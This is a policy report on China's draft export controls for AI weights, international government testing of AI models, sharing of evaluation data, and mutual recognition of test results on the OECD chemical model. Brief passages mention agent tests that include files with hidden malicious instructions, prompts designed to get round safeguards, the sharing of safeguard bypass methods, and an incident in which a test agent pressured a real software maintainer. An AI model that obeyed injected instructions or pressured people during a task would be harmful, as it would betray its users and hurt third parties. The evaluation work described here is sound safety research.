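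An automatic licence is meant to let a company export almost as soon as it reports the export. The ministry offers it for deployment on a developer's own foreign cloud "and other" cases of manageable risk, so some rented servers may qualify too. That matters to companies such as Z.ai, which sells its models through Amazon's cloud. Automatic licences would also cover having chips made abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards.

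The draft is stricter on limited transfers than on open release. A developer needs an ordinary licence, with a technical review, to give unpublished weights to one foreign bank, but can get an automatic licence to release them to everyone. The US Diffusion Rule had the same oddity. Under the Chinese version, the government would at least know which weights were about to leave the country. The easier treatment of open release is also deliberate, since the ministry says it wants to support open-source development. But companies cannot rely on the automatic licences until the ministries publish the final text and the application procedures.

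### A large open-weight release under the draft

Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, shows how this might work. It ranked fourth in the world on one widely used index in July 2026, during the eleven days when Moonshot offered it only as a service, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. The draft would not control its weights, because they were public before October. But suppose the draft had already been law that summer.

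Moonshot would first have needed to check its training data. If it had used core data, K3 would have been a prohibited technology, and presumably no licence could have made publication legal. Otherwise K3 would have been a restricted model because of its size, and the ranking would have confirmed this.

On 16 July, Moonshot could have opened the service to foreign users from servers in China without a licence. To speed up the service for Europeans, it could have put a copy of the model on its own servers in Frankfurt under an automatic licence. If a bank in São Paulo had asked on 20 July for a private copy to run itself, Moonshot would have had to apply to the provincial authorities before signing a contract, and the bank would probably have been better off waiting a week.

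On 27 July Moonshot would have reported the release, received its automatic licence and published the weights. The São Paulo bank could then have downloaded them without involving the Chinese government. Moonshot's private training code and unpublished checkpoints would have stayed restricted. An improved version that Moonshot later made for the bank but did not publish would have needed an ordinary licence if it still had more than two trillion weights.

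So the draft would hardly have delayed K3. In its answers, the ministry does not say whether officials could refuse an automatic licence, which matters more than the paperwork. If they could, they would have had time to test K3 during the eleven days of hosted access and stop the release. Otherwise, Beijing would learn about a dangerous model just as it became impossible to recall.

### Registration before the rules exist

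The registration scheme has applied since 16 October and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. It requires companies to register online before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let its owner or controller become a foreign entity. The Ministry of Commerce can add cases by notice. The scheme also covers exports that were already under way when it began, so a developer that had delivered half the files under an existing contract had to register before sending the rest.

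Registration forms require details of the exporter, recipient, destination, purpose and value of the export, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). They also require the technology's code in the draft list, its secrecy grade, and the circumstances of any export made without a contract, according to ChinaTalk. The last requirement may be aimed at open-weight releases and sharing within a corporate group, which can both happen without a contract. Companies must decide for themselves whether the scheme applies to them.

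The ministry says it wants to understand companies' export needs, manage technology better and prevent risks. ChinaTalk found no such scheme with any earlier revision of the catalogue, and thinks Beijing is collecting data to decide what to license. Collecting data first is a sensible way to write a rule about a new kind of export. It would have helped the US Commerce Department, which set its own control on weights without first recording who was sending them where.

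Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that the proposed bans and restrictions are not yet in force, so even a technology on the prohibited list needs only registration for now, not a licence, unless an existing law already restricts it. Companies therefore have a reason to act before the final rules arrive. ChinaTalk makes this point about open-weight models in particular, because anything a developer publishes before then will already be publicly available.

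Two developers registered within a week. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) quotes a translation in which the companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which sounds like official approval. The Chinese sentence, reported in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, says that they completed the registration formalities and completed open-sourcing and licensing for use abroad, and does not mention the government granting rights.

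The announcement suggests that officials expect developers to register open-weight releases, although the three cases named in the scheme do not mention publication. DeepSeek took part even though, according to ChinaTalk, none of its models exceeded two trillion weights. It may have been relying on the top-ten test, preparing a larger model, or being careful. Neither company immediately replied to questions from Reuters.

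The rule on foreign control follows a dispute over Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but the Chinese government reviewed the deal and had it reversed. Provincial officials had previously disagreed about whether selling a company's shares could be a technology export. Such a sale now clearly requires registration if the company owns a listed technology, and ChinaTalk expects the final rules to require a licence.

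Past revisions suggest that companies may be registering for some time. The ministries consulted on battery technology in January 2025 and published the new catalogue that July. An earlier draft, from January 2023, became final that December. By then the ministries had dropped an entry on making silicon wafers for solar panels, according to South China Morning Post's *China brings in new export controls on hi-tech products amid US rivalry*. A similar pace would put the AI rules between April and September 2027. Such concessions can be temporary, since wafer-making technology is back in the October draft.

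### Safety, trade secrets and leverage

The ministry's stated reason for the rules is safety. It warns that criminals or hostile groups could use AI-generated malicious code against power networks, defence companies or government systems, and says the rules will help keep AI under human control. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* presents the same argument in English alongside the promises to open-source developers.

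This explains the ban on malicious-code technology well, but not the rules for large models. An attacker could still use a restricted model through an API or download it the day it is released. A model's high ranking for training efficiency or number of users is also a poor measure of its danger. The rules would do more for safety if officials could test a model before publication and withhold the automatic licence, but the ministry has not said they will do this.

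In ChinaTalk's view, the entries on large models, chips and computing clusters mainly protect intellectual property. The draft supports this view because it puts training code and optimisation methods under the same control as weights. Chinese developers publish their weights but usually keep their training code and data-processing methods to themselves. But Chinese leaders do not fully separate this aim from security. In a 2020 speech, Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property affects national security.

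World Journal's *反制美封鎖晶片 中收緊AI大模型出口 關鍵技術納管* describes the draft as retaliation for US limits on chip sales. The ministry denies that the draft is aimed at any country and calls the revision routine. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that the revision was "more than routine maintenance" because it covers three industries in which China has a growing advantage.

Beijing has considered going much further. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that cites Reuters, the ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and the options included a ban on publishing them. CNAS saw the October draft as a potential shift away from China's long support for open-weight models. Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, had noted in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that the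 government already had the power to limit open releases. He took its failure to do so as a sign that officials were not yet worried enough about the security risks.

A ban would also harm China. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that open releases let developers around the world improve Chinese models, which partly makes up for the shortage of chips. Fear of dissent seems an unlikely motive for a ban. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that officials are confident in their control of the Chinese internet, where users must verify their identity and the models themselves have some political restrictions built in.

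The draft lets Beijing keep these benefits while making it easier to restrict open releases later. If officials decide that a model is too dangerous or too valuable to publish, they could remove open releases from the list of automatic licences without designing a new system. The draft is therefore weak evidence that Beijing intends to end open releases.

### Countries that rely on Chinese weights

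Webster wrote in July that Chinese laboratories provided nearly all of the world's up-to-date open language models. In October the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* called the Chinese models the global default and said they win mainly on price. Any company with servers can offer a published model, so competition pushes the price down towards the cost of computing.

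Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that published weights end dependence on a single supplier whose government could disable a country's AI overnight. A country would still depend on that supplier for newer versions.

Suppose a group of hospitals in Nairobi runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers and has adapted it to medical notes in Swahili. If China stopped open releases tomorrow, the hospitals could keep running and adapting their copy, but after a year or two they would be using an old model while attackers used newer ones. They could switch to hosted access, which the draft does not restrict, but they would then have to send patient records to a foreign provider that could end their access. Or they could move to another country's open-weight model and repeat much of the adaptation and testing.

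Lawfare compares this with the construction of telephone and broadband networks, when Chinese companies sold subsidised equipment to many of the same countries. Ethiopia came to depend on its network and needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to recover some bargaining power. The comparison doesn't quite fit open weights, since a hospital can copy a model file but not a telephone exchange. It fits better when a country also buys the servers, technical support and later versions from Chinese companies.

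China has offered better treatment to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July. The ministry promises extra help with exports needed for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making among members. It has not said whether this help would include the weights of restricted models, or whether members would keep receiving those weights if China ended automatic licences for everyone else.

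## Exchanging evaluation data between governments

Nine countries and the European Union compare their methods of testing AI through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The countries are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member and discusses test methods with the United States separately. The network has published three joint tests, which are the best public record of the evaluation data that governments send one another.

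The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched it in May 2024. The network's founding statement mentioned that members might exchange evaluations but did not set out how. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the members changed the network's name and mandate in December 2025 and now concentrate on the science of measuring AI.

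Britain is coordinating the network, abbreviated NAAIMES, in 2026. In July the members completed their first guide to good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice on choosing tests, drawing out a model's abilities, comparing results and keeping logs. The network's founding statement referred to "the science of AI safety", while the new guide (NAAIMES, 2026) puts more weight on helping businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence.

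### Three joint tests

| Published | Institutes that ran models | Models | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Britain, Japan, Australia | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages, hacking |
| July 2025 | Singapore, Britain, Australia, EU, France, South Korea | Unnamed, both open-weight and closed-weight | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, hacking |

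The first exercise showed how easily competent teams can get different scores from the same model. On the maths test, all three teams gave Llama eight worked examples and let it reason step by step. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports scores of 96.4 per cent for the American team, 94.8 for the British and 89.9 for the Singaporean. The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted the model's final answer in different ways and allowed it different lengths of reasoning. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. If the teams had exchanged only scores, they might have attributed the difference to the model instead of their software.

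The reading test produced a larger gap, although this time no team had made a mistake. The model scored 82.7 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British team's. The Americans had let the model reason before answering and had spent longer refining the instructions they gave it. A government that receives a foreign score therefore needs to know how much effort the testers put into getting the model to perform well.

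For the second exercise, the members translated over 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and ways round a model's safeguards. Singapore ran them all and used another model to grade the answers. Each institute then had people check the grades in its own languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the grading model disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 per cent in Japanese.

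The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The agents received 156 tasks in each language, such as finding a fake passport or handling a file with a malicious instruction hidden in it. The tools were simulated, so the agents could do no real harm. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. The agents were somewhat safer than these figures suggest, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or misusing a tool. The two grading models disagreed with people on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

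In the hacking part of that exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU ran two open-weight models on 119 tasks and varied the settings. The choice of task set mattered most. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference, although the choice of instructions had mattered in the 2024 reading test. Testers may therefore not know which small differences in method affect the results until they compare their work.

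The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the other participants used a version of one task set that US testers had published. It remains a member of the network, and NIST announced the network's list of agreed practices on a US government website in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Adan and colleagues found no published joint test after July 2025.

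### What crossed the border

The members sent each other tasks, translations, code, marking guides, transcripts and scores. Probably the most sensitive transfer on record was in the second exercise, when France gave Britain an internal hacking test of 13,000 prompts. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that Britain ran each prompt ten times on Mistral Large and that members then analysed the records of the runs. France presumably had to accept that several other governments would see at least some of its prompts.

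The first two exercises would have raised few other security concerns. They used models that anyone could download, so no developer had to trust a foreign government with anything. The tests covered ordinary crime, data leaks and practice hacking puzzles, but not biological weapons. Governments seem to do more sensitive work in pairs. The United States and Britain signed a memorandum in April 2024 that lets their institutes share researchers and information (Hemmadi, 2024, *U.S., U.K. AI Safety Institutes to jointly develop tests*), and the two tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in 2026.

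The exchange was also uneven. Kenya wrote ten fraud and phishing tasks for the third exercise, Singapore ran them, and Kenya marked the results in Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. An institute that doesn't run models contributes knowledge but may be unable to repeat the test or decide what to test next. The records don't show whether the two countries chose this role, and Canada's case suggests that money is not the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work.

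### The five kinds of data

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025), a researcher at King's College London, proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to give the network. An institute would start with information that would be useful to share, then consider whether it might contain company secrets and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If neither risk applies, the institute should share the information by default. If either clearly applies, it should withhold the information from the network but might still give it to a close ally. It should decide all other cases individually.

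Sharing test tasks lets more institutes run the same test and lets speakers of other languages correct it. But each new holder is another place the tasks can leak from. Thurnherr puts detailed methods, including tasks, in the middle group. In July 2026 the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposed that evaluators keep a large part of each task set private, because a developer can use even a published portion to generate similar training material. If every institute uses the same tasks, they will also all miss the same dangers, a risk Thurnherr calls a research "monoculture".

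Elicitation methods are in the same middle group. Sharing them can help, as in the 2024 reading test, where the British team would probably have scored nearly ten points higher with the American method. But a method for testing weapons knowledge would be dangerous to leak. General software for running tests is much safer to share. Britain's Inspect toolkit is public, and using it from the start saved the network time in the second exercise.

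Thurnherr has no separate category for transcripts. By her two criteria, transcripts are among the hardest data to share, because they combine most of the other kinds of data. They are also the most useful for checking someone else's work, as the three teams found in 2024. An institute could reduce the risk by sending transcripts only for tasks on which two teams disagree.

When governments share scores, timing matters most. Thurnherr would keep a model's results out of the network until the model is on sale, because a leak could help the developer's competitors and damage the developer's trust in the institute. After that, she would decide case by case. Even then, a rival or an attacker can learn from a score which line of research is worth pursuing. But early scores let other governments prepare for a model before their citizens start using it, and scores that arrive after launch lose much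 of that value.

Thurnherr and the Canadian AI Safety Institute differ somewhat on whether to share details of weaknesses through the network. Thurnherr thought it was a poor place for detailed reports of security incidents at AI companies, since a leak could help someone steal a model. The Canadian institute lists the network's members among the trustworthy parties to whom evaluators could securely send ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Those are a different kind of weakness, and a developer can often repair a safeguard on a hosted model within days. Sharing them is reasonable for a hosted model if the developer hears first, but much riskier for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot repair downloaded copies.

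### Laws that can block a transfer

An institute may not have the right to share the data it holds. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented closed-weight model, gives Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) transcripts under a contract that restricts them to AISI's staff. AISI can't share them with Japan without the developer's consent, and if it presses for consent, it could lose access to the developer's next model. The AI Act's confidentiality rules similarly limit what the EU's AI Office can share.

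Secrecy laws are stricter still. President Trump's June 2026 order classified the American process for testing hacking abilities, so US officials can show it only to people the government has cleared. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States already exchange intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, and could probably extend that practice to AI tests. Not all of the other six countries or blocs in the ten-member network have such arrangements with the United States. If all ten members receive the same material, it can include only what the least trusted member is allowed to see.

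Export controls matter mainly when a transcript contains something technical and unpublished, such as working attack code. US export rules generally do not cover information that is already public, so the network's public task sets were much easier to send abroad than secret ones would have been.

Transcripts can also contain personal data. The third exercise largely avoided this problem by using simulated tools, but a test on real conversations or with real internet access would not. In AISI's July 2026 accident, an agent pressured a real software maintainer, whose details may well appear in the transcript. A French institute could not send such a transcript to its US counterpart under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which covers only companies that have signed up. The two public bodies could instead sign a binding agreement with safeguards, which the GDPR allows. Removing the names would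 usually be simpler, though an institute can't do that reliably for thousands of transcripts without checking them.

### Testing without showing everything

Developers want to keep their models private, as testers often do their tasks. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a position paper, argues that external testing works well only if both can do so, and that current methods protect testers' secrets particularly badly.

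The most common method is to send the test to the model. A Japanese institute with secret hacking tasks could submit them to Heron through an API and read the answers. This keeps the weights hidden, but the developer's servers receive every task. The developer could promise not to keep or study the tasks, but the institute would have little means of checking. The institute could instead give its tasks to a government that already has access to Heron, much as France gave its hacking test to Britain. The developer then doesn't have to deal with another government, but it still receives the tasks, and the government running the test sees them too.

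A sealed computing environment could run the test without revealing the developer's weights to the institute or the institute's tasks to the developer. The two sides would first agree on and inspect the program that runs the test. The developer would then send encrypted weights to a protected machine, and the institute would send encrypted tasks. The machine's chip would produce a signed statement identifying the program it was running. After checking the statement, each side would release the key to its own files. The program would run the test, send out the agreed results and delete everything else.

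Very little information could escape through those results. If the program reported only a pass or a fail on each of 156 tasks, its output would be 156 bits, or about 20 bytes, while Heron's weights fill two terabytes. The results would still show both sides what Heron could do, but both would have to trust the chip's maker and accept the risk of the memory attacks that *CloakLM* describes.

The bigger drawback is that nobody could read the transcripts. The three teams in 2024 could not have found out why Singapore's score was low. Live supervision, which AISI introduced after its July accident, would be difficult too. An automatic monitor inside the sealed machine could stop a run, but the people responsible would have to trust it without being able to watch it. Sealed testing therefore suits fixed questions with clear answers better than it suits agents with internet access.

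The third option is to test at home and share the scores but not the tasks. This hides the tasks, although the scores still reveal the model's strengths and weaknesses. To make the scores easier to interpret, the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends describing how the evaluators built and checked the task set, adding invented examples, and giving a range with every score. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might score from 74 to 89 per cent on similar questions, so another model's score of 87 per cent does not prove that it is better.

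A recipient still has to trust the tester's software. Two institutes could reduce their reliance on trust by first testing the same public model on public tasks and comparing everything, as the network did in 2024. If their results matched, each would have more reason to believe the other's scores on secret tasks. Accepting those scores instead of running its own tests would be a further step, and a matter for mutual recognition.

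### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China want to exchange some of the same information, but they trust each other far less. Their first attempt, at talks in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was US national security adviser during the talks, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. In spring 2026, alarm in both capitals about Anthropic's Mythos revived the idea of an emergency channel.

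On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he had proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng a system for reporting dangerous AI incidents. Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* reports that the Americans kept chip controls, which had derailed the 2024 talks, out of the AI discussions. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel at their summit that week, and *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that the White House promised another high-level exchange by November.

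Test methods became part of the public agenda on 10 November, when Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later, VOA reported that the incident channel was not yet working and that senior officials were relying on direct contact.

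The two presidents met again in Shenzhen that week. Bessent's main announcement afterwards was that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. His account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* does not mention test methods. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that even the military agreement did not appear in any written statement. By early December there was no public sign that the two countries had begun to exchange test methods or opened the incident channel.

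If the governments do exchange methods, they will probably start with general descriptions. Thurnherr would share these by default, but China can already read the network's published guide, so the main benefit may be the chance to ask questions. The governments are much less likely to exchange tasks and transcripts, partly because transcripts are useful for distillation.

An incident warning requires less technical detail but more preparation at home. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to require its AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on what was serious enough to pass on. He thinks one likely trigger is an agent that breaks into computers in the other country. In that case, a government could report the time of the attack and the systems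 affected without explaining how the model worked. A flaw in software that both countries use would be much harder to report, because a warning early enough to be useful would also help the other side's hackers find the flaw.

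## Mutual recognition of tests and certificates: a working precedent and the proposals for AI

Governments that exchange evaluation data can still repeat every test themselves. Under mutual recognition, they agree in advance to accept each other's results, which saves time and money but makes them depend on foreign laboratories. Chemical regulators have had such an agreement since 1981, but there appears to be none for frontier models.

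### How chemical regulators share test results

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide must show each government how it affects people and wildlife. Testing one new active ingredient costs about €21.5 million, according to *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries. The company might have to repeat much of that work for every country with its own test methods. The OECD addresses this problem through its Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system, which covers safety studies of products such as pesticides, medicines, cosmetics and industrial chemicals, except studies on human subjects.

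MAD has three parts, beginning with common test methods. The OECD's Test Guidelines describe how to carry out each test, so that laboratories in Osaka and Lyon do it the same way.

The second part is shared standards for laboratory practice. In the 1970s some governments discovered that laboratories had sent them fraudulent studies. The OECD responded with its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which govern how a laboratory works, whatever it is testing. They cover who is responsible for a study, what equipment and written procedures the laboratory needs, and how it records and archives raw data. An inspector can therefore audit a study long after it ends (OECD, 2015).

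The third part is mutual inspection. Each government runs a monitoring programme to inspect the laboratories on its territory and audit some of their studies. Normally every ten years, a team of two or three inspectors from other countries evaluates the programme by reading its documents and observing a full laboratory inspection. Because countries check one another's inspectors, none has to visit thousands of foreign laboratories.

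Other countries must accept a study if it followed the common methods and practice, the laboratory had been inspected, and the national programme had passed its evaluation. The OECD applies these conditions to its own members too, so a member whose programme has not passed cannot insist that others accept its data. Acceptance also depends on the type of product. If a country's programme covers only industrial chemicals, other countries need not accept its pesticide studies.

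The duty comes from a 1981 decision of the OECD's governing Council. Such decisions legally bind every member that does not abstain. According to the OECD, members must accept data produced with the common methods, but the decision only recommends that they use those methods. A country can keep its preferred national test, but it cannot reject a foreign study for not using that test. Companies can report a refusal to the OECD's staff.

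Under the system, states recognise each other's data but make their own decisions. A government cannot ask for a repeat of an accepted study, but it can interpret the results as it likes, require further tests if it needs more information, and ban the product. Suppose a Japanese study finds that a pesticide harms bees above a certain dose. After accepting the study, France could ban the pesticide and Australia could allow it with limits on spraying. Governments would probably never have agreed to a system that made them accept each other's decisions.

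Countries outside the OECD join in stages. According to the OECD, a newcomer must accept data from all participating countries from the start, though none of them has to accept its data yet. It sets up a monitoring programme, attends meetings and training, and observes evaluations in other countries. Once its own programme passes evaluation, the OECD Council can invite it to join with the same rights and duties as a member. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have joined this way, but China has not.

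A 2019 study estimated that the OECD's whole environment, health and safety programme produces a net saving of about €309 million a year. Almost 99 per cent of the gross saving came from tests that companies did not have to repeat. Using industry surveys, the OECD assumed that without the programme a second country would reject 30 per cent of the data on industrial chemicals and 35 per cent of the data on new pesticides and disinfectants. Nobody can observe those rates, but the programme costs only about €8 million a year, so it would pay for itself even if the true rates were a tenth as high. The OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety* now gives a saving of around €410 million a year, while its *Testing of chemicals* gives the older figure.

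A single agreement also requires much less diplomacy, since the 45 countries in MAD would need 990 bilateral treaties to get the same result.

### What went wrong between the EU and the United States

In 1998 the EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement covering six sectors. In most of them, laboratories on each side would certify that products met the other side's rules. Neither side had to change its own rules. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) reports that by 2016 only two of the six sectors were working, and that they covered about a fifth of the trade the two sides had hoped for.

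| Sector | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | Working since December 2000 | Growing use of international standards |
| Electromagnetic interference | Working since December 2000 | Simple rules, close links to telecoms |
| Leisure boats | Worked from 2000 to 2006 | New EU noise and emissions rules fell outside the agreement |
| Electrical safety | Never started | US agency insisted on checking European laboratories itself |
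| Medical devices | Defunct in 2003 | Different views of risk, unfinished preparations |
| Medicine factories | Never fully working in its original form | US regulator wanted to examine each EU country separately |

The dispute over electrical safety is a useful warning. Under the agreement, the US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, was to rely on European authorities to visit European laboratories. OSHA then received applications from 15 countries, largely in languages other than English. It rejected several, insisted on making its own visits and began charging for them. The European Commission concluded in 2004 that a political agreement cannot guarantee that an independent agency will carry it out.

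The sector for medicine factories recovered after the two sides started again. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assessed the inspectors of each EU country in turn. The FDA recognised the first group in November 2017 and the last country, Slovakia, in July 2019, 21 years after the original signature. Recognition for veterinary medicines was not complete until May 2026. The second attempt worked more like MAD, because the FDA examined the foreign inspectors before it had to rely on them.

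An agreement on ships' equipment went much faster. The EU and the United States concluded it in 2004. Both had already adopted the International Maritime Organisation's rules, so their laboratories were testing for the same things.

### The proposals for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, rather than firms, by checking whether their oversight of AI met international standards. Other states could then refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting specialised chips to them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) develops the chip restriction into a treaty under which only states with a certified system for regulating frontier AI could import advanced chips.

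Under this approach, known as jurisdictional certification, an outside body checks the national regulators, which is a strong version of MAD's third part. The approach depends on the other two parts but does not supply them, because the organisation could not assess a country's testing without agreed methods and practice to compare it with. States would also risk more than they do under MAD. A country that failed certification could lose export markets and its supply of chips, whereas one that fails an OECD evaluation can still sell its chemicals, although others may repeat its tests. The threat of these losses would be a powerful reason to join, but it would also give rivals a reason to suspect that the examiners were enforcing a particular country's trade policy. Belfield accepts that building such institutions may take decades.

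Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) give more attention to the first two parts of MAD in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. They propose a consortium of AI developers and independent evaluators that would coordinate tests and produce standards, and the plan includes accreditation. They wanted to fix a market with few evaluators, poor knowledge sharing and a danger of races to the bottom. Their list of publicly known outside evaluators in September 2023, which they said was incomplete, had six names.

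A consortium could probably start sooner than a treaty organisation, because it would not need every government's consent. For the same reason, no government would have to accept its results. Developers would also help run the body that tests them. Chemical industry experts help develop the OECD's test methods, but governments adopt the methods and inspect the laboratories.

Government testing institutes are closer to MAD than either proposal is. The international network's ten members have run three joint tests and written a guide to good practice. These are early versions of MAD's first two parts. The members do not inspect one another, and none has to accept another's results. The EU AI Act's route for recognising foreign assessment bodies does not cover general-purpose models.

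Some Chinese institutions want comparable tests as well. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference with contributors from Alibaba, Huawei and the British Standards Institution, calls for coordinated safety evaluations that other countries can compare and review (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026). It also found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were weaker in evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. A country with no real testing programme has nothing for foreign inspectors to evaluate, so at first it could join a mutual recognition scheme only by accepting other countries' data, as newcomers to MAD do.

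British Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the newest plan on 30 November 2026, saying that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. "Independent checks" could grow into all three parts of MAD, or could mean only that each developer hires a consultant. The outline does not specify who would do the checking or whether other countries would have to accept the result.

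Britain's own law is an awkward starting point because, until there is a British AI bill, Britain would be asking other countries to rely on checks that British developers can refuse. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before such a bill, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

### Two correct scores for one model

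A common test method has to specify the setup as well as the questions. The setup is everything the tester puts around a model, such as its instructions, tools and memory. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3 per cent with the standard setup. Both figures come from ARC Prize, which runs the test, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

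The choice of setup can reverse a ranking. In another November article, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup. That was almost nine points higher than Astra's score on the same setup. A regulator who compared Fable's standard score with Astra's adapted one would think Fable was 21 points behind.

ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, but scores on tests of hacking or weapons knowledge also depend on the setup, and those scores may decide whether a model goes on sale. If country A restricted models that scored above 80 per cent, the rule would apply to Astra under one setup but not the other. Both scores are valid. The standard setup is better for comparing models, and the adapted one gives a better idea of what a determined user could achieve. An AI version of the OECD's Test Guidelines should therefore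 require both setups, along with a record of how much time and computing power the testers spent on the adapted one.

The OECD can publish its test guidelines in full because reading them does not change how toxic a manufacturer's pesticide is. AI evaluation tasks, however, can leak into training data, so countries would have to agree publicly on the testing procedure but keep many of the tasks secret.

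### A model that changes after the test

Suppose country B's institute tests Heron, the invented closed-weight model, in February. With its filters off, Heron completes 30 of 120 hacking tasks, or 25 per cent. Country A requires extra safeguards for models that score 40 per cent or more. On 10 March it accepts B's result and lets Heron go on sale without the extra safeguards. On 10 May the developer releases an update under the same name. Further training has made Heron better at coding, and it would now complete 54 of the tasks, or 45 per cent, but nobody has retested it.

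B's test was accurate and A was right to accept it, but a model that breaks A's rule is now on sale in A. A chemical company that changed its molecule would have a new substance to test, while Heron's customers may not notice that they are using a different model.

B should therefore specify in its certificate exactly what it tested. It could record a hash of the weights, a short code calculated from the file that in practice changes if even one weight changes, and list the filters, tools and standing instructions separately. If the developer later changed only the filters, A could keep relying on the February result, because B ran its tests with the filters switched off. New weights or a powerful new tool would put the result in doubt.

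A still has to decide what happens while it is in doubt. If its acceptance lapsed with every new set of weights, a developer that updated monthly would spend most of the year waiting for tests. But A would miss the change in May if its acceptance lasted a full year regardless of updates.

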